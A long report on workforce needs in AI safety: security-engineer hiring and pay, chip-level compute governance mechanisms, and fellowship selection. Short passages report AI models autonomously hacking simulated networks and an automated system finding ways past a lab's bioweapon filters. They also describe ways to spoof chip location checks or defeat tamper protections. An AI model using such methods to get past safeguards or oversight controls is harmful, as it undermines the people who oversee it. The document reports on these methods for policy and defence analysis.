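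The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that the most advanced might have started on level 4. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to government hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. If both estimates are right, the two companies gained about one level at most in a year and a half. But the first estimate was one speaker's guess, and the second relies on anonymous sources.

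Level 5 looks much further away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for reaching it, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan those years ahead. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that data centres that only run finished models could already reach level 5 with proven technology, such as data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. But a site where hundreds of researchers train and alter models every day would be much harder to seal off.

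None of this proves that security engineers are scarce, because a company may stay at level 3 to avoid slowing down its research. If extra checks take 20 minutes of an eight-hour day from each of 1,000 researchers, the company loses the work of about 42 researchers. Executives might mind that more than the cost of a larger security team.

Companies do sometimes delay a model to improve security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic might wait even longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Six weeks is barely enough time to advertise a senior post and interview candidates, so existing staff will probably have to make most of the improvements.

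### What adverts and salaries show

Nearly half of AI companies' postings on the 80,000 Hours job board are tagged "information security". This is good evidence of demand, but the companies would need many of these people even if they had no interest in safety, because they have customer data, trade secrets and extremely valuable model weights to protect.

We can compare different jobs at one employer using METR's adverts. The research salary below comes from METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted in March, although another version of the research advert that year offered only $250,000 to $450,000.

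| METR post | Advertised salary | Experience required |
|---|---|---|
| Application security | $328,000–579,000 | 7 years in security, software or a related field |
| Cyberforensics | $402,048–578,583 | Investigating severe security incidents from start to finish |
| Research | $285,548–503,116 | Not given here |
| Infrastructure | $285,548–428,581 | 8 years with cloud infrastructure |

The application-security range is about 15% higher than the research range at both ends. Cyberforensics has almost the same maximum as application security, but its minimum is 41% above the research minimum. Seniority probably explains much of that higher minimum, because hardly anyone early in their career has investigated a severe attack from start to finish.

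Seniority doesn't seem to explain all of the difference in pay, however. METR asks for more years of experience from infrastructure engineers than from application-security engineers, but the maximum pay it offers infrastructure engineers is about a quarter lower. This suggests that METR pays extra for security skills, although years of experience are a crude measure of seniority and METR may have raised its pay between adverts.

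Security engineers' pay premium over researchers may also be smaller than it looks. METR has said it might pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more than the advertised range. UK AISI seems to use the same salary scale for security engineers and research engineers. It may find the two roles equally hard to fill, or a government department may have little freedom to pay them differently.

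No AI safety employer appears to have published how long its security posts stay empty. A job board listed METR's application-security post on both 1 August and 20 October 2026, so METR may have been trying to fill it for at least 80 days. But a job board also still listed METR's research post three months after METR advertised it, and job boards sometimes keep adverts up after a post is filled. These dates are not evidence that security posts take longer to fill than research posts.

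METR's flexibility about location is a slightly better clue. It normally expects technical staff to work from its Berkeley office, but for cyberforensics it would only "ideally" like people there and is happy to be flexible. Barnow and colleagues would expect an employer facing a real shortage to relax its conditions like this.

### Where security engineers come from

Millions of people work in cybersecurity, and much of what METR wants would be familiar to them. Its job adverts mention Amazon's cloud services, Okta (a login service) and Kubernetes (a program for managing containers), which ordinary technology companies also use. For the application-security job, experience of AI security research is preferred but not required. Higher pay should therefore attract security engineers faster than it attracts people with research judgment, who take years to train. In Arrow's model, that means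 a larger *m* and a smaller lasting shortage.

Still, most security professionals probably lack skills or experience that these employers need. Many write policies, check compliance or watch for alarms, whereas METR and UK AISI want people who can write production software. METR's investigators must also understand how companies train and deploy frontier models well enough to work out why an agent misbehaved. Security staff usually defend against outsiders and dishonest colleagues, and fewer have had to contain a program that their employer runs on purpose and that may try to escape.

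Few places teach this combination. SANS, a security training organisation, offers a course on penetration testing of AI systems (attacking them to find weaknesses). AI safety fellowships mostly train researchers, and employers seldom ask for research and security skills together, so fellows have little reason to learn both. UK AISI trains software engineers in security on the job, starting with at least a year on platform and product security. This opens the job to many more people but requires experienced security engineers with time to teach.

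UK AISI also narrows its pool by requiring a higher clearance for security engineers than the basic one all its recruits need. They should normally have lived in Britain for five years. The institute will sponsor people who do not have clearance yet. People who already have it are also attractive to defence contractors and intelligence agencies.

Banks, cloud providers and technology companies want many of the same engineers. A bank can offer well-paid work in an engineer's own city, and a frontier AI company can offer shares on top of a salary. Neither requires the engineer to care about AI safety, although some who do may prefer METR. Competition is probably fiercest for people who could help a company move from level 3 to level 5. Few people have defended a network against a determined government, and most of those who have probably learned how in government or at a very large technology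 company.

Small organisations can hire outside security experts part-time, as METR does from Calif, an option they lack for research. If ten nonprofits each need an expert for five weeks a year, one person can serve them all. But an occasional consultant won't know what a normal evaluation looks like, and the client has to trust another outsider with its secrets.

### How AI's hacking skills change demand

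On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model had first got through the institute's much easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

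GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 says a real attack would be harder because, in the test, the model ran without its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar improvement in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

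In September 2026 Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes from software makers. That had changed by 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software, originally meant for testing defences, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. They exploited only weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

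Cheap attacks should increase demand for security engineers throughout the economy. Suppose an attacker spends $50 on each of 1,000 companies and gets into 1% of them. That is ten break-ins for $50,000, so it becomes worth attacking companies that hackers used to ignore. After the December test, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Companies that take this advice will start competing with METR for the same engineers.

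But AI may also do much of the defending. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI can find flaws, detect intruders and respond to attacks on a previously impossible scale, which gives defenders a temporary advantage if they act quickly. Some evidence comes from an automated system Anthropic built to find ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the system met the company's goal of matching or beating the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme.

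Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defence is harder to automate than attack. In Martin's summary of the argument, an attacking program gets a clear signal of success when its exploit works, but a defending program often gets none. The defending program also acts on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Anthropic's success fits this argument rather well, since finding a way past a filter is an attacker's task with a clear sign of success.

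Other evidence supports Chismon. According to SANS, 1Password researchers had two frontier models write more than 6,000 patches for six complex vulnerabilities in an experiment. More than half of the patches failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or both. METR wants AI tools for forensics because an incident can involve tens of thousands of actions, too many for people to read. But according to Ottenheimer, METR said in its report on the Hugging Face attack that its analysis agents often missed important findings and uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating.

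Chismon's own agency still plans to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks, so the argument is about how soon this will be safe. Until then, the effect on hiring depends on whether AI increases the work faster than it speeds up the workers. Suppose ten engineers each handle 100 alarms a week. If AI lets each handle 300, but attacks increase the total from 1,000 to 4,000, their employer needs 14 engineers. If the total only doubles, the employer needs seven.

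The effect will probably also differ between jobs. Sorting alarms and searching for known flaws look easier to automate than deciding what to do during an attack. In May, METR had to decide whether to turn off nearly all its public services before it knew how serious the threat was. An AI could have recommended the shutdown, but someone at METR would still have had to decide whether the disruption was worth it.

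## How large is the need for hardware and chip-security engineers?

Some proposals would use control over AI chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI development, an approach called compute governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for starting with chips: large training runs need buildings and power that are hard to hide, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the amount of calculation can be measured. Much of the work is writing and enforcing rules, which takes no engineering, but engineers are needed when a government wants a chip to prove something to people who don't trust its owner.

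### Proving where a chip is

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around this by buying chips through other countries. One way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known address send it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, so if the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China.

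In practice the estimate is less precise. Light travels through optical fibre at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, cables don't run in straight lines, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes five milliseconds, a chip in the same building could seem to be as much as 750 kilometres away. An early prototype exists for Nvidia's H100. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, a funding call that closed in June 2025, asked for a version accurate to between 100 and 500 kilometres.

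A smuggler can't send a signal faster than light, but one who extracted a chip's secret key could have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list other tricks, such as taking over one of the servers or using a private high-speed line to make a chip seem closer. The private line works only if the server judges distance by typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light. The check also can't locate a chip that hasn't been installed, because the chip can't reply.

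Building this takes firmware engineers (firmware is the software built into a device), people who know cryptography and networks, and someone to test the security by trying to steal the key. Not many are needed. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. A million dollars would pay about three senior chip engineers for a year.

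### Restricting what a chip will run

A chip can also block software that its maker has not approved. The maker stores a public key in the chip's permanent memory. At start-up, the chip uses that key to check the digital signature on its first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece, and so on. If someone has altered a piece, the signature no longer matches and the chip won't start normally. iPhones use similar hardware security to keep out apps from outside Apple's store.

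Engineers could build a licensing system on top of this. The chip would run at full speed for a set number of operations and then slow down until it received a new signed licence. A government could withhold licences from chips that fail a location check.

Ansari compares several designs. One spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a single guarded processor between the chip and the outside world. It is easier to protect, but one successful attack defeats it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

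The first design needs chip designers as well as firmware engineers. Both designs need people who can manage cryptographic keys, since anyone who stole the maker's signing key could approve their own firmware. Both also need engineers who can stop an owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that reliably count their own operations, and another four years before enough of them are in use.

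### Noticing that someone has opened the box

An owner who wants to defeat these measures can drill into the chip. Engineers detect this by surrounding the chip or server with a mesh of fine conductive tracks and constantly measuring the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes the readings, and a small circuit then erases the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign anything. A simpler approach uses seals that leave evidence of tampering for an inspector to find later.

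False alarms are a serious difficulty. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and each enclosure gives a false alarm once a century, about three chips a day would lose their keys. The enclosure must also let heat out and let technicians replace broken parts. This work requires electronic engineers and embedded-systems engineers, who write software for small built-in computers. It also requires people who attack hardware professionally, for example by working out a key from tiny changes in a chip's power use, or by disturbing its voltage so that it skips a check.

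The enclosures don't have to be unbreakable. Longview Philanthropy thinks a hostile government that doesn't mind being caught could probably defeat them, so it aims to deter owners who would cheat only in secret. Ansari likewise recommends hardware that reveals tampering, modeled on nuclear inspections.

### Who is hiring

A few start-ups hire engineers for these purposes. TamperSec, which makes tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware, has advertised for an electronic engineer and an embedded-systems engineer. Lucid Computing, which works on ways to verify what AI chips are doing, has advertised for a hardware engineer, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Hardware Engineer* listing. It has also advertised for a second engineer with skills in areas such as cryptography, hardware security or networking. Recruiting from Scratch's *Founding Member of Technical Staff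 (Hardware)* advertised a post at an unnamed start-up that protects AI data centres.

That makes five technical posts. There are surely others, some unadvertised, but these companies are still hiring their first few engineers. The unnamed start-up had raised only $3 million, so one engineer at the top of its pay range would cost it a sixth of that every year.

Think tanks also hire people with hardware knowledge, though usually for work other than chip design. *AI hardware*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, estimated that in mid-2023 about 10 to 20 full-time staff focused on existential risk were working on compute governance, plus 3 to 12 who used hardware trends to forecast AI progress. The most common role was research, including interviewing experts and writing policy briefs, for which experience designing chips would be useful. The guide was unsure whether governments were ready to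 hire hardware experts directly.

Philanthropic money could pay for a few more teams. Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million through its call. At $250,000 a year per person, including overheads, that would pay for 8 to 40 years of one engineer's work. Longview also considered using a grant of the same size to start an organisation that would build a working FlexHEG in two to three years. It sought founders with industry experience in designing, manufacturing and securing hardware. That combination is demanding, but a founding team needs only a handful of people. An earlier Survival and Flourishing Fund round, announced in the fund's *Application Announcement*, also paid for FlexHEG research.

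### Why chip engineers stay where they are

Chip makers need the same skills for commercial reasons. Customers who put valuable models on a chip want to know that nobody has altered its firmware. Duke Capital Partners' *Principal Platform Security Architect*, a listing for an AI chip start-up, says the largest cloud customers won't use a chip they cannot verify. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to secure the boot process, identity and firmware of its own AI hardware. Nvidia has advertised for a *Senior Hardware Security Architect, GPU* and for an offensive hardware security researcher, who attacks the company's chips to find weaknesses.

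| Employer | Post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| TamperSec | Electronic engineer | $120,000–150,000 in San Francisco; £45,000–65,000 in London |
| TamperSec | Embedded-systems engineer | $130,000–160,000 in San Francisco; £50,000–70,000 in London |
| Unnamed start-up | Founding hardware engineer | $200,000–500,000 |
| Nvidia | Hardware security architect | $152,000–287,500 plus equity |
| Nvidia | Offensive hardware security researcher | $184,000–356,500 |

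Nvidia's architect post covers two levels, and the lower one pays up to $241,500. An engineer who moved from the midpoint of that lower range to the midpoint of TamperSec's range for embedded-systems engineers in San Francisco would lose about $52,000 a year, or 26%. TamperSec offers stock options, but Nvidia's shares are much easier to sell. The comparison is rough, because TamperSec's advert is undated and its posts may be more junior. TamperSec asks for solid circuit-design or firmware experience and treats knowledge of secure hardware as a bonus, so many ordinary electronics engineers could qualify. This may also be a way of coping with the pay gap.

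Nobody appears to have published a count of the engineers with these skills. They can't be extremely rare, since Nvidia asks only for a master's degree or equivalent experience and three to five years of hardware development with an interest in security. 80,000 Hours warns that industry jobs may be more appealing than lower-paid policy or research work. Engineers who want chips to report their location might also stay in industry because they could do more to make that happen at Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald assign both the firmware and the servers to chip makers, and Longview Philanthropy expects that major chip makers may design and manufacture whatever mechanisms the world adopts.

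### Would a law create the jobs?

The most relevant American bill is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop chip smuggling. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a House committee approved it in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it among three chip bills likely to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. These are presumably the same three, so the Act may soon become law.

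The Chip Security Act would probably create few engineering jobs. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. That is too short for designing new circuits, and the bill requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Some of the work could go to inspectors and lawyers, because the department can choose audits over location checks based on signal delay. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed some companies to certify that they still had their chips.

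Licences that slow a chip down are even further off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches. The passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under either reading, chip makers would not have to hire anyone to build such mechanisms.

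Chip makers may not need many new people for location checks either. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Newsroom America also reported that in December 2025 Nvidia announced software for monitoring chips across data centres that could indicate which country they are in. If Foster is right, Nvidia already employs most of the people it needs. The bill also lets the department settle for something easier if the requirements prove infeasible.

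There are also ways to catch smugglers without changing the chip's design. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten, and only the signal-delay check needs new firmware. In another, officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a place such as an embassy. If an owner has secretly sold 100 of 1,000 chips, a request for 20 of the 1,000 has about an 88% chance of including a missing one. Visual inspections are easier to fool. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with the right labels, which is an argument for checks that require a response from the chip itself.

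### Few posts or a large shortage

80,000 Hours' guide is the clearest call for more hardware experts, but its author, Erich Grunewald, was unsure whether the field needed many more people or only a few. Grunewald had heard from researchers that the need was strong. Grunewald also noted that nobody in the field was an expert on some aspects of AI hardware, so a single person who understood them could add a lot, though one hire could meet that need. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which proposes such mechanisms, and co-wrote the paper on verifying exports, so the call for people and much of the case for the technology come from the same person.

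None of the employers above has publicly said that it failed to fill a post, so the evidence for a large shortage consists of advocates' calls for more people and a funder's search for teams. It's still quite plausible that individual posts are hard to fill. Suppose 2,000 engineers worldwide have the right skills, and one in 200 would leave a chip maker for this work. Those ten people would be enough for five vacancies but far too few for a hundred.

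There would probably be a hundred vacancies only if countries agreed to limit AI and used chips to help prove their compliance. Baker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that common security features would have to be unusually secure for this purpose, and that countries might have to replace chips that fall short. Even *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which supports FlexHEG, lists feasibility problems with the original design and says that such devices could govern only the most advanced AI.

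Ansari doubts the timing. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least developed. They work best while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, which may not be the case for much longer than it would take to develop and deploy them. Someone who starts training as a chip-security engineer now is counting on governments wanting the hardware before chip production becomes less concentrated. If they don't, the engineer is still fairly safe because there are commercial jobs at Nvidia and its customers.

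## Why do so many applicants fall short of what employers want?

Many people trying to enter AI safety start with a fellowship that pairs them with an experienced researcher for a few months. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish such fellowships in 2026, although many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal's fellowship typically accepts about 3%.

These rates make the competition look a little worse than it is, because people apply to several programmes. If 10,000 people each apply to five programmes with 1,500 places between them, only 3% of applications succeed, but 15% of the people get a place.

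Jobs are becoming harder to get. The 80,000 Hours job board has listed an average of about 1,200 AI safety and security jobs a year, including policy and senior jobs. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the field was growing by about 25%. If applications grow by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, the number of applicants per job doubles in about four years. Yet hiring managers say that few applicants meet their standards.

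### Who applies

The median MATS fellow is 27, according to Kidd. The youngest are 18, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. About 20% of fellows don't have a bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already have a doctorate.

Those figures describe the people MATS accepts. The best source on applicants is MATS (2026), an analysis of the programme's own selection data from five rounds. It is unsigned and its commentary sometimes contradicts its tables, but the tables are unusually detailed. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for the summer 2026 programme, a success rate of 5.7%.

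Applicants don't seem to lack degrees. In the round before that, 35% had a bachelor's degree, 36% a master's and 28% a doctorate, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Judging by degrees, they look better qualified than the fellows Kidd described, though the two sets of figures may differ in how they count people who are midway through a degree.

Applicants' referees give a rough idea of their work history. In summer 2026 each applicant could name two referees, and MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts them by employer. About 35% of applicants had a referee from university AI research, 15% had one from the AI industry, 13% had one from some other industry, and only 11% had one from an AI safety organisation.

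MATS applicants could choose more than one track, and 76% chose empirical research, 31% theory and 13% compute infrastructure. Of the 277 who chose compute infrastructure, six (2.2%) got an offer from any track, compared with 6.4% of those who chose empirical research. MATS may have had few places for infrastructure work, so the lower rate doesn't prove that these applicants were weak. But MATS supplies much of the field's new talent, and it is producing very few people interested in compute infrastructure.

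### What employers ask for

The hiring managers BlueDot interviewed at more than ten organisations wanted people with a strong track record, which could mean years of professional work or a few impressive projects. Their ideal engineer had written high-quality code somewhere demanding, such as a big technology company or a fast-growing start-up, and could help a junior colleague stuck on a bug. Their ideal research lead was a recognised expert who had taken studies from the first question to publication. Talented 27-year-olds might well have impressive projects, but very few are recognised experts.

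Job adverts also favour experienced applicants. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 openings from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only about four (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers. These had a word such as "intern" or "junior" in the title, or asked for no more than two years' experience. In contrast, 46% had senior titles. Eleven adverts stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four.

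Nearly half of the openings fall into neither group, so the share of openings a beginner could realistically get might be anywhere from 6% to 54%. The sample also includes jobs such as chief of staff, which are of little use for understanding the hiring of engineers. AIS Hiring Snapshot found a similar early-career share on Anthropic's job board, although most of the jobs there are not safety work.

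Some typical applicants would meet a four-year minimum. A 27-year-old who became a programmer at 22 would, but one who stayed at university for a doctorate might not, depending on whether the employer counts research as experience.

### Where applicants fall short

Many applicants have little practice with large shared codebases, which are hard to find outside big employers. Hiring managers told MATS Research that they also want people who can write code to suit how long it will be needed. Someone who has only worked alone may never have had to think about this.

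Others have not finished a substantial piece of research. Kidd said that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, and that a fellowship without a good result is often not enough to get a job. Even a good paper may not be enough. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team in that time.

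Independence probably explains some of that difference. A supervisor with six spare hours a week can look after six people who need an hour each, or two who need three hours each. An applicant who does excellent work but needs a lot of guidance can therefore take up more of a team's time than their work is worth.

Too many applicants also hope to come up with new research directions, which few organisations hire newcomers to do. According to Kidd, most of the people known for doing so developed their ideas during a science PhD or after years at a place like MIRI. Kidd would discourage someone who is already good at running experiments from giving that up to look for a new paradigm.

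### Why references count for so much

A former colleague can tell an employer whether a supervisor did the difficult parts of an applicant's paper, which the employer can't learn by reading it. This helps explain why the hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted a known colleague's word over publications or interviews. They saw little value in ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant."

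Suppose that 10 out of 100 candidates are independent enough for a job. If professors praise 9 of those 10 and also 72 of the other 90, a candidate they praise has an 11% chance of being independent enough, hardly better than the 10% for a random candidate. If the referee is instead a safety researcher whose standards the employer knows, and who would recommend 7 of the 10 but only 5 of the other 90, a recommendation raises the chance to 58%.

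This is a sensible way to choose, but it shuts out experienced engineers from other industries. An engineer who has kept a bank's systems running for 15 years may have several managers who would vouch for them, but nobody in AI safety knows how high those managers' standards are. To get a useful reference, the engineer must first work with someone in the field, and getting that work already requires a useful reference.

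MATS's figures fit this account. The table shows what share of summer 2026 applicants with each kind of referee got an offer or a place on the waiting list. The overall share was 8.6%. The last column, from MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, compares mentors' ratings, out of ten, of fellows in the previous cohort with and without that kind of referee.

| Referee's employer | Applicants | Offer or waiting list | Difference in later rating |
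|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | +0.33 |
| University AI research | 772 | 11.3% | −0.49 |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | −0.33 |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | −0.31 |

Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation succeeded at more than four times the rate of those with a referee from an industry other than AI. Applicants with referees from government or other university subjects had success rates of about 10% to 12%. The difference may come from what applicants learned while working at a safety organisation rather than from the referee.

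The ratings give less support for relying on where a referee works. Fellows with a safety referee did slightly better, but knowing about the referee added nothing to what MATS's reviewers had already learned from the rest of the application. Those with a university AI referee were more likely to be selected in one cohort but had lower ratings in the other. These differences are all small, and the last row covers only five fellows. The comparisons are also based on referees' employers, so they don't test the value of a frank opinion from a trusted colleague.

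### Do employers overlook able outsiders?

Some people blame employers. Eighteen experienced professionals gave interviews in 2026 about trying to move into AI safety. They described job adverts that bundled several jobs into one and used terms that nobody outside the field would search for. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another took a work test for a skill that was not the main one in the job description. Three organisations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field.

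Employers had complaints too. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Some applicants could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs, and some with impressive CVs did badly in work trials. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified.

These interviews are weak evidence about engineers. Many of the 18 interviewees came from areas such as policy, law, operations and communications, and most had come forward after reading an article about problems in AI safety hiring.

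Still, the criticism could easily apply to technical jobs. Suppose 400 people apply for an engineering post, 12 of them could do it well, and the employer has time to interview 40. If the first round of screening is no better than chance, the 40 will include about one of the 12, and the employer will conclude that good engineers are extremely rare. If the screening catches half of the 12, the employer will have six good candidates for the post. Poor screening can therefore make a profile look scarcer than it is.

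Long applications may also put off people who already have demanding jobs. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one unsuccessful application to MATS, including 13 hours applying to particular mentors.

### How well selection tests predict performance

MATS has compared its selection test results with fellows' later performance, which few employers in the field seem to have done publicly. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a commercial coding test over three cohorts. A randomly chosen accepted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among fellows, however, scores were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

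Programming ability may still matter despite this. Only accepted fellows have ratings. Most of them probably scored fairly well on the test, and those who didn't must have impressed MATS in some other way. The test may be good at screening out people who can't program but bad at ranking those who can.

The rest of the application is not much more informative. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the measures from the application stage together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. These figures overstate how well applications predict ratings, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data. The analysis seems to use five measures for the earliest cohort and nine for the others. With so few fellows, the same number of random measures would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% on average, so the application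 predicted ratings in the earliest cohort no better than random numbers would.

A newer test tries to measure research judgment by asking applicants to assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 47% of the top-scoring group got an offer or a place on the waiting list, compared with 12% of the bottom group. This shows that mentors tended to favour people who scored well, but the analysis came too early to show whether those people did better research. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as highly on average as the top group, so the test may not work for long without supervision.

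MATS concluded that it can hope to spot people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest applicants is mostly guesswork. Performance in a short fellowship differs from performance in a permanent job, and employers may have better tests. But if they face similar uncertainty, an employer who picks one person from 20 strong applicants has probably rejected several who would have done just as well.

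### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Fellowships have the best record. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. However, programmes that take a few percent of applicants choose people who might have succeeded anyway. A fairer test would compare how many of the last people MATS accepted, and how many of those at the top of its waiting list, were working in the field two years later. MATS had 63 people on the waiting list in summer 2026, but nobody appears to have published this comparison.

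It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three help employers recognise an able person but don't make the person more able. That help is worth a lot if employers are overlooking good candidates, but much less if there are too few of them.

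Fellowships also take up the time of senior people, who are already in short supply among employers. MATS, for example, has about 100 mentors for roughly 120 fellows in each cohort.

Some hiring managers suggested to MATS that mentors give every fellow a standard evaluation at the end of the program, covering research judgment, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort, but the evaluations might be less informative than they seem. When MATS mentors rated fellows on four qualities, MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation, so an employer might learn that a mentor liked a fellow but not whether the fellow can work alone.

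A paid trial lets the employer observe a candidate's work directly. Some of the managers MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials, which they thought could assess four to five times as many candidates as a fellowship, though the candidates would produce less research. If ten people each need three hours of supervision a week, a four-week trial takes 120 hours of a senior person's time. Candidates who already have a job may be unable to take a month off, and they are often the experienced people employers want. No AI safety employer appears to have published how well its trials predict later performance.

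Shorter tests can be almost as realistic. To work with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda at MATS, applicants spend about ten hours on a small research project, using any tools they like, and present what they found. Kidd pointed out that rejected applicants at least have a project to show other employers.

Retraining experienced engineers makes the most sense when they lack only a background in AI safety. BlueDot's hiring managers did not require years of work in the field, and about half of Anthropic's technical staff arrived without machine-learning experience. MATS also invites technical researchers who have none. But Kidd said that many people still can't get hired after moderate retraining, and nobody seems to have published separate results for experienced engineers.

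Money may stop some engineers from training in AI safety. MATS's winter 2027 stipend is $19,200 plus free housing, and an engineer on $200,000 a year earns the stipend amount in five weeks. For infrastructure and security jobs, which mostly use skills learned elsewhere, employers may do better to hire engineers first and teach them about AI safety at work, as UK AISI does with software engineers who move into security.

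One advantage of published work is that anyone can produce it without an employer's permission. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record was the best single predictor of whether they published after the programme, in the two cohorts that had such a score. The samples were small, and people who have already published would be expected to publish again. The result also has little bearing on engineers, whose best work often belongs to a former employer and is confidential. They could instead show their ability through public code, such as the PyTorch contributions Jones suggested.

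In summer 2026, 15.2% of returning applicants to MATS got an offer or a waiting-list place, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Some returning applicants had probably improved since their last attempt, but weaker ones may also have given up rather than reapply.

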